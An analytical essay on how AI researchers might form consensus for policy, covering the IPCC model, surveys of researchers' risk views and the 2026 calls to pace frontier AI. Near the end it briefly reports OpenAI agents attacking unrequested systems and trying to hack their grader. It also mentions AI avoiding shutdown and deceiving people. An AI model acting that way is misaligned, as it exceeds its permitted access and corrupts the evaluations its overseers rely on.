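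IPCC lead authors must record views that are scientifically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view", according to slides on the IPCC's rules published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. When governments approve a report, the IPCC's general principles (2013) similarly require them to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain the differing views and record them on request.

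Finally, government delegates meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the part of the report that most politicians and journalists read. They discuss it line by line with the authors, who make sure that any changes are consistent with the full report. The governments accept the full report without a line-by-line discussion (IPCC 2024, fact sheet on approval).

Line-by-line approval gives governments considerable influence. *Politics of approval*, an academic study of these sessions, describes them as governments' last chance to control what the authors have written or make it more prominent. It adds that delegates often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session begins. The authors can block false statements but apparently cannot always keep true ones in the summary. During one recent session, Finland tried to state that fossil fuels were the root cause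 of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the sentence did not appear in the summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*.

Government approval weakens the IPCC's text, but it also makes the text harder for governments to dispute. Bommasani's pilots would copy the scientists' part of the process and leave out government approval. That would protect researchers from diplomatic objections, but it would also remove one of the main reasons governments pay attention to the IPCC. A minister could ignore a NeurIPS consensus without going back on anything the government had agreed to.

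The IPCC also avoids recommending policies. It can describe what would probably happen at different levels of emissions, but governments choose the targets. If NeurIPS followed the same rule, it could report how well the amount of computation used to train a model predicts its capabilities, but not tell a legislature where to set a legal limit. Bommasani seems content with this, though readers who see only his title might expect researchers to agree on the policy itself.

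Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC relies on thousands of volunteers and publishes its main reports roughly every six years, according to Pearce and Mahony's case study, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023). Six years before the 2026 conference, OpenAI was just starting to sell access to GPT-3, and an assessment of that model would be little use to anyone regulating AI now. A NeurIPS working group would have to choose narrower questions and answer them within months.

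### What consensus can leave out

Seeking consensus can lead a report to understate risks. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would flow much faster into the sea, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on numbers. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that a drive for consensus tends to obscure such extreme possibilities, which policymakers also need to hear about.

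The IPCC partly corrected this in its 2021 report. It warned that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and marked this finding as low-confidence. A consensus process can therefore deal with extreme outcomes if its rules require authors to discuss them even when they cannot agree on a probability.

NeurIPS would need such a rule from the start because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, as Bommasani acknowledges. Without one, a working group might publish ten agreed findings about unreliable or biased software and nothing about people losing control of AI. Some readers would conclude that the experts were not worried, when the experts had failed to agree.

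*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence should inform policy but objects to making governments wait for a high standard of proof before they regulate. It argues that the available evidence on AI is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years, and AI companies could do the same.

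They propose policies that produce evidence. A government could require developers to register their most capable models, assess the risks, report serious incidents and give outside researchers access. Each of these rules would help show whether AI is dangerous, and none depends on already having proof that it is.

Bommasani would probably support many such measures, since he also wants better evidence and complains that basic information on how people use AI models is missing. He acknowledges that consensus often forms slowly and that governments sometimes act without consulting scientists. But he wants researchers to work harder at reaching consensus so that governments have it when they need it, while Casper and colleagues want governments to begin before consensus exists.

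Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on timing, at least for rules meant mainly to collect information. Their argument also exposes a risk in Bommasani's pilots. If a NeurIPS working group spent a year on thresholds and reported that experts were divided, a company that opposes any threshold could cite the field's most prestigious conference as proof that the science is unsettled. The group could make this harder by stating which facts its members agreed on and whether the remaining dispute was about evidence or values.

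### Two objections

Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that NeurIPS already helps scientists reach consensus, since its peer review affects which results they believe, and that it already publishes work on policy. He also argues that its scope has always grown. In 2024 it gave an award to a paper on collecting feedback for AI from people in many cultures, a topic that would have been unthinkable at the first conference in 1987.

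These replies show that NeurIPS could take on the task, but not that it should. Researchers usually come to accept a result gradually, as others repeat it and build on it, without an organiser announcing the outcome. A conference can publish policy papers on both sides without endorsing a conclusion, but if it tells governments what the field believes, members who disagree may feel misrepresented. The growth in scope does not resolve this problem, because members can still disagree about the new subjects a conference accepts.

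His best reply is that he would keep to technical questions, such as which evaluations people can trust, and avoid asking whether governments should regulate AI at all. That limit would answer most of the objection if NeurIPS held to it, but doing so might be hard. Researchers who trust an evaluation may still oppose a law that relies on it, and they would know while discussing the evaluation that their answer could make the law more likely.

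A practical version of the objection is that NeurIPS might struggle to find volunteers for a serious year-round process, since it could not get a third of its position paper reviewers to respond in 2025. Bommasani would answer that the pilots are small. He hopes to recruit people who have already written policy papers in large groups from many institutions, and they would probably be more reliable than assigned reviewers.

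The other objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Some experts predict that AI will replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies first that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached consensus, so AI researchers should at least try. This is a fair argument for a small trial, but climate scientists were in a better position to agree. By 1988 they had a well-tested theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat, and they could compare predictions with temperature records. AI researchers have no comparably tested theory of what the next generation of models will be able to do.

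His second reply is that people with opposing views can still want some of the same things. Researchers who worry about discrimination today and those who worry about extinction could both support better ways to measure what AI systems do. This seems right, and a working group could start there. But better measurement would not resolve their disagreement about which risk deserves more money or stricter laws.

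Bommasani's third reply is that experts can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. He quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found high-level consensus that people should judge openly released models by their marginal risk, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. The example supports his reply because the experts agreed on a method, but that method can miss the cumulative risk of many releases, so it may favour one side of the dispute before anyone has measured the risk.

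Bommasani's replies are strong enough to justify the pilots, mainly because little would be lost if the pilots failed. The replies give less reason to expect a full process to produce agreement on the questions where policymakers most need it.

### Other bodies in 2026

Since Bommasani wrote his paper, NeurIPS has gained more competition as a place to form consensus. The best-established alternative is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A second edition followed in February 2026, and the team published shorter updates in between, which partly solves the problem of speed.

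The report summarises what experts know and where they disagree, and it does not recommend policies. Bommasani considers it the best synthesis of evidence available, but does not want its authors to try to form a consensus as well, because writing the report already takes more than a hundred people many months. He would prefer them to report the results of a separate consensus process. The two jobs are hard to separate, though, because authors who write that experts broadly accept a claim have to decide what counts as broad acceptance, and other experts may treat their wording as the consensus.

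The United Nations has created a body closer to the IPCC, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly agreed to set up in August 2025. Bommasani left it out of his comparison because its function was still unclear and the American president's hostility might endanger it. The General Assembly went on to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals and must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel has a better claim than NeurIPS to represent the world's countries, but it lacks the support of the United States government, which regulates many of the leading AI companies.

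Smaller groups have agreed on more specific proposals than most large bodies have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together invited scientists, mostly from China and Western countries, for private discussions that end in a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But the organisers invited people who already took the dangers of AI seriously, so the statement is poor evidence of what researchers in general believe.

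The Singapore Consensus is the closest anyone has come to carrying out Bommasani's idea. In April 2025, while ICLR was meeting in Singapore, about 100 experts from universities, companies and governments in 11 countries gathered to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. This is at least a partial exception to Bommasani's claim that nobody had a process for forming consensus. It also shows that a major conference can provide the occasion for such a process without running it, since Singapore's government hosted the meeting and participants came by invitation. The participants agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on what to restrict, because a company can support research into controlling AI without promising to delay a product.

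Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can harm consensus, because each group may reach a different conclusion and let policymakers choose among experts. When he wrote, this was a reason for NeurIPS to move first, but it may now be a reason to take on a smaller job. The Safety Report and the UN panel rely on selected experts, and the two dialogues rely on invited participants. None of them regularly surveys the tens of thousands of ordinary researchers at a conference, or checks whether their answers change after they have heard the other side. NeurIPS could do both and pass the results to the other bodies, without having to speak for the field.

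## What do AI researchers agree and disagree about?

No conference regularly surveys its own researchers, but outside groups have surveyed thousands of them and questioned smaller panels of experts in more depth. Most respondents think that AI carries serious risks and that more should be done about them. Their views on particular governance mechanisms are less clear, because few surveys have included questions that would reveal disagreement about them.

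### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most detailed study of 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause various levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They also gave reasons for their ratings, so that the others could learn from them before the next of the three rounds.

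The panel first estimated the risks assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were. On average, it gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 16.6% for reckless competition between developers or states.

A "catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds might not be equivalent, and that experts may have pictured different ways of reaching the same threshold. One expert might have imagined an expensive software failure and another a war, and both answers would have raised the same percentage.

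The Delphi method is good at removing disagreements that come from misread definitions. But the study's main results are averages, which can be the same whether experts agree or are split. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and it would have been the same if half the panel had answered 3% and the other half 40%. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study estimated that average but doesn't show much about how closely the experts agreed.

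The experts also rated who was responsible for each risk, meaning who could address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. They broadly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

The experts rated the risks again for a scenario in which people had put "pragmatic mitigations" in place. Five risks stayed above 10%, down from 18, although all 24 stayed above 5%. This suggests that the experts expected precautions to help. But they considered the mitigations as a group and did not assess whether licensing, for instance, would work better than audits or compute thresholds.

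The panel was also not representative of the machine-learning community. People who think AI risks are exaggerated have less reason to spend three rounds rating them, so the average ratings may be higher than those of a random group of researchers.

A survey of conference authors avoids some of that problem. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of those contacted replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

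These estimates are rough. In the previous survey, in 2022, one group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment from any AI cause. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance of the same outcome specifically because people could not control advanced AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Grace (2022) suggested that the gap might have arisen because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%.

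Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a broader criticism, that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. Grace replied in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, that people had misunderstood the method and so underestimated how robust it was. The 2024 paper warns that experts' forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. That matters less here, because even a wrong forecast can be a good record of what researchers believe.

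### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They didn't ask for probabilities because they thought that would treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how much their opinions vary.

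The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and went by email to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a website for research not yet peer reviewed. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. The analysis excluded people who had not confirmed their consent, leaving 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results describe academics much better than company staff.

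Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 10.6% wrote about malicious use of AI, 9.9% about incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the possibility of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology whose main dangers come from how people use it.

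The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It used separate categories for aligning AI with human values or keeping control of it (4.0%), advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). Together the five categories come to 12%, or less if some answers fell into two of them. Some of the people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of mass-casualty weapons. Even so, no single worry dominated, and at least 88% wrote about something outside those five categories.

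The team also compared researchers with members of the British public who had answered similar questions in 2023.

| Opinion | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups disagreed much less about harms. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible negative effects were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public and were surprised by how similar their priorities were. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, although those based in Britain did not answer very differently from the rest.

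Other surveys have also found that researchers are more hopeful than the public but still see risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite one by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of the technology. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. About 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

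### Whether to slow down

Although few researchers name existential risk as their main worry, more than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Sandle (2026) reported the survey in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

The two findings are compatible because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single chief worry, while the survey that Sandle reported measured support for a policy. A researcher who worries most about unemployment might want slower development so that workers have time to retrain. Another might see a 10% chance of extinction but write "misinformation" because it is already happening. Someone who fears extinction most might still oppose a slowdown because a less careful country could take the lead.

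The UCL survey suggests that concern about existential risk and opposition to rapid AI development do not always go together. According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten of the researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed outnumbered the researchers who named existential risk by more than ten to one. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable were more likely than doubters to name existential risk or alignment, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though the survey did not define the term.

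The surveys also differed in their samples and dates. The UCL survey took place in the summer of 2024, more than two years before Sandle's article, and its respondents could have published on any branch of AI. Opinion may have changed since then, but surveys with different wording and respondents cannot show by how much.

Sandle's figure also deserves less weight than the others because it is a headline result in a news report. "More than half" would be much better evidence about the field if it came from a random sample of conference authors than if it came from volunteers on a campaign's mailing list. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that many people would want to keep separate. Signed statements don't show how widely a view is held either. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to control the pace of development, was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, but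 nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined.

Grace and colleagues had asked a better-specified question in 2023. They asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The assumption ruled out one of the main practical objections to a slowdown, that only careful developers would slow down, but opinion was still evenly divided. If the survey from November 2026 drew on a similar group, researchers have become much more cautious in three years.

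The American public seems to lean more clearly towards caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up the result of another poll, taken the month before, as a wish to slow AI development but not stop it.

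### Why experts disagree about the danger

Experts with very different forecasts can still agree on why the speed of AI progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an expert panel that compared slow and rapid AI progress. The panel's forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was about five times as likely if progress was rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

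Researchers disagreed about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into protective measures. The disagreement is partly about politics, so better tests of AI models would not resolve it. People who trust governments to react in time also have less reason to support strict rules in advance.

In 2023 the same institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, many of them forecasters with strong records, and had them exchange arguments for eight weeks. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

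This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a conference debate will produce agreement on extreme risks. These people had far more time than a conference could offer and were still more than a hundredfold apart. But the organisers had picked people with opposite views. Most researchers are somewhere in between and may be easier to persuade.

Severin Field looked for another explanation for researchers' disagreements in a survey published in 2025. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with some AI safety researchers, and about 10% replied. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Those least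 familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

Reading the arguments for worrying about AI may make people more worried, but people who already worry are also more likely to seek those arguments out. With only about a hundred volunteers, Field could not distinguish between these explanations. Of the volunteers, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many must have thought the subject important without knowing its standard arguments.

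### What researchers want done

Researchers have been more consistent about the need for safety research than about the speed of AI. In 2016, 49% of those surveyed thought society should give safety research higher priority. Grace reported a rise to 69% in 2022, and the figure was 70% in 2023. Zhang and colleagues, a separate team, found 68% in their 2019 survey. But more safety research is easy for researchers to support, because it gives their profession more work and restricts nobody.

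Two-thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This support is more telling because many of the respondents create such systems and could be held responsible themselves. But "responsible" could mean anything from a moral duty to a liability to pay damages, so respondents may have agreed with different versions of the claim.

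In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had to choose between two aims. About 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The word "acceptable" made the first option hard to reject, so the result shows less about what the members value than a forced choice usually would.

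Many experts also want more regulation in general. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a sample of the public. It found that 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The two groups shared this concern despite having very different expectations of the technology.

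The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but more than 80% thought AI governance would be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic bodies such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI.

### When the questions turn to mechanisms

The UCL survey shows how agreement can shrink as the question becomes more specific. More than 65% of the researchers wanted some limit on the text and images that companies use to train AI models, and only about a quarter would have let companies use anything publicly available. But those who wanted a limit disagreed about which one. Among university researchers, 47% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of those in industry. Others preferred a system in which creators can opt out. Neither option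 had a majority in either group.

An opt-out rule would let a company use millions of pictures whose owners didn't know they could opt out, while a permission rule would make the company find those owners first. If a conference reported only the 65%, the field would look ready to recommend a law, even though its members had not agreed on what the law should require.

Most of the researchers also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. Yet their most common main concern was malicious use, which a developer can do little to prevent once anyone can download the model. Researchers can reasonably hold both views, since a majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research, and open models give outsiders some independence from it. But anyone writing a rule on releasing models would have to decide how much misuse to risk for that independence, and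 the survey included no question about this trade-off.

The best-known survey on mechanisms looks much more encouraging. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and six colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt. Of those experts, 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 practices. For several practices, including risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly.

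Almost nobody in the group objected to outside audits in principle, which is useful for a regulator to know. But this is weak evidence of a consensus on audits as a mechanism.

Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite to their survey, and many of those people worked on AI safety or governance. The 55% response rate is excellent for a survey of this kind, but it cannot correct for a narrow invitation list. On average, AI company staff agreed with the proposed practices more than academics did, possibly because companies already followed some of them. If so, the staff were partly approving of current practice.

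Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing. An outside audit takes time and money and gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets, but a respondent could support one without considering how long to delay a release, or whether to wait if a competitor did not. Respondents did not have to choose between practices either. A company with a limited safety budget cannot do all 50 equally well, and a list of practices that are all popular does not help it decide where to start.

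Finally, the statements left the hardest decisions open. One statement was that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts could agree with this even if one would pause over a model that gives slightly better advice on making poisons and another only over a model that can escape human control. A working mechanism would need to specify the test, the score that triggers the pause, who decides and the conditions for starting again, and the experts might disagree about each of these.

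A more demanding survey would include the trade-offs of each measure. Respondents could judge, for example, whether a company should wait three months for an audit even if its closest rival releases a similar model in the meantime. They could also divide a fixed budget among ten practices, or choose between two complete draft rules. Support would probably fall well below 98%, but a conference or a government could rely much more on the support that remained.

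### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People decide whether to speak up for a measure partly by guessing how others will react, and those guesses can be badly wrong. In 2022 Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked each person whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree. The main results come from 327 people, about 5% of the researchers who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues.

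Only 17% of respondents agreed that bigger versions of existing methods, given the computing power and data likely to become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed on average that 47% would agree. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued ideas from linguistics and other sciences.

Few people replied, so some of the gap may come from the sample. If enthusiasts for bigger models were too busy to answer, the guesses about the whole field were more accurate than they look. But that effect would have to be very strong to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that believers in scale were more prominent, so their colleagues overestimated their numbers. The UCL team suspects something similar about AI risk. In a passage that Tech Brew quotes, it argues that the range of researchers'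 views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

Michael and colleagues also asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. A researcher who held that view in 2022 might easily have felt alone, though, if nobody in their department talked about it.

None of these surveys has asked researchers to guess how many of their colleagues would support a particular mechanism. NeurIPS could add two questions to the surveys that Bommasani proposes to run before and after a debate, asking attendees whether they would accept mandatory outside audits and what share of those present they think would. If actual support were much higher than the guesses, some researchers who had kept quiet about their support might be willing to voice it. If it were lower, supporters would learn that they still had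 people to persuade.

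## What happened when AI company staff asked for a way to slow development?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed the same request to the United States government. Researchers and campaigners had already published four prominent statements about advanced AI, each with a different request. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed only one of them.

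### The earlier statements

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab paused.

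The letter's critics had different objections. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, thought it dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments intervened, and he thought governments should not halt a technology they did not understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

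Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this one, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Critics objected that executives were warning about a product they kept building, and that the statement did not commit them to anything.

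In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. It gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. A month later the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. The statement did not specify how to determine whether scientists had reached a consensus.

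| Statement | Request | Who should act | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs, or governments if labs refused | Over 30,000 people, but not the heads of the three labs |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nobody named | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, and the heads of all three labs |
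| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | Over 200 people at launch, including some senior lab staff |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | Nobody named | Over 100,000 people, but not the heads of the three labs |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support an effort to develop tools for pacing | US government | 1,171 AI company employees, including Anthropic's chief executive and several chief scientists |

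### Whether vaguer statements drew broader support

The extinction statement, the vaguest of the five, had far fewer signatories than the pause letter, the most specific, so the number of signatures does not show that vagueness attracts support. The totals are hard to compare, though, because the organisers had different rules about who could sign. The Future of Life Institute invited the general public, the Center for AI Safety wanted scientists and other notable people, and only company employees could sign the July statement.

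A better test of a statement is whether people with something to lose from it signed. By that measure the vague statements did better, since the heads of the three labs signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. The superintelligence statement gave less detail than the pause letter about how its ban would work, but the lab heads did not sign it either, presumably because a ban would have stopped their most ambitious projects. Company leaders' decisions therefore seem to depend more on what they would have to give up than on how vague a statement is. But vague requests rarely require anyone to give up much, and five statements are too few to separate the two effects.

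A small group can be much more specific than a large one. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, had 25 authors, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and researchers from China, Europe and North America. They described it as a consensus paper, but acknowledged in the abstract that researchers lacked consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

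They still made detailed proposals. They called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted regulators to require companies to register their frontier systems, report incidents and give outside auditors deep access from the start of a model's development. Developers would also have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They also wanted governments to prepare to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, halt their development.

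Bengio and colleagues dealt with disagreement about the future by proposing rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. If progress is slow, the strict requirements never apply, so a sceptic who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting them. But people still have to decide which capabilities should trigger the rules and how to detect them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

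Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the paper, later signed the July 2026 statement, which asks for much less. By then Dragan worked at Google and Song at Meta. Someone who wants licensing can also support a first step towards it, so their signatures do not show that they had become more cautious about regulation.

### What the July statement asked for

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the statement had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July. According to the signatories, AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argue that society might therefore need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

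The signatories then asked the US government to "support" work with other countries on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. "Support" could mean money, diplomacy or public statements. The tools could include inspections of data centres, limits on computing power or a shared way to measure progress, but the signatories did not specify which tools they meant, who would decide to use them, or when. As Stan points out, they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

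The request still went beyond a general expression of concern by identifying a missing capacity and asking a particular government to help supply it. By signing it, people from rival companies also publicly acknowledged the same problem. The leading signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer; and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

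The personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* show that people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the statement because it made more people aware that coordination might be necessary, and he wanted labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered US support essential to the liberties of the free world. Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to understand how AI was changing society.

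With a more specific text, these people would have had to choose. If it had called for a voluntary agreement between labs, for instance, Schulman would probably have been pleased, but someone who distrusted the labs might not have signed.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei made a more definite proposal in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. This was a considerable change from January, when he criticised some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for demanding "extreme actions" without enough evidence. By June, he thought that measures such as transparency laws, which mainly preserve options for later, were not enough (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026).

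Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

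His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking whether those governments comply.

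The evaluators come first because nobody would trust a promise to slow down without a way to verify it. The second step is legally difficult, as Amodei acknowledges, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals about what they will produce. That gives companies a reason to involve the government even if they would prefer to reach an agreement themselves.

Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous AI. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, he argued, which makes extra time more valuable. This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown now. It is a less convincing objection to the pause letter, because the letter's supporters also wanted time to write safety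 protocols and set up independent oversight, and the companies could have used both in 2026.

### The opposition

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Altman had also called for US regulation and an agreement between the US and China. But *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described growing disagreement in the industry over regulation.

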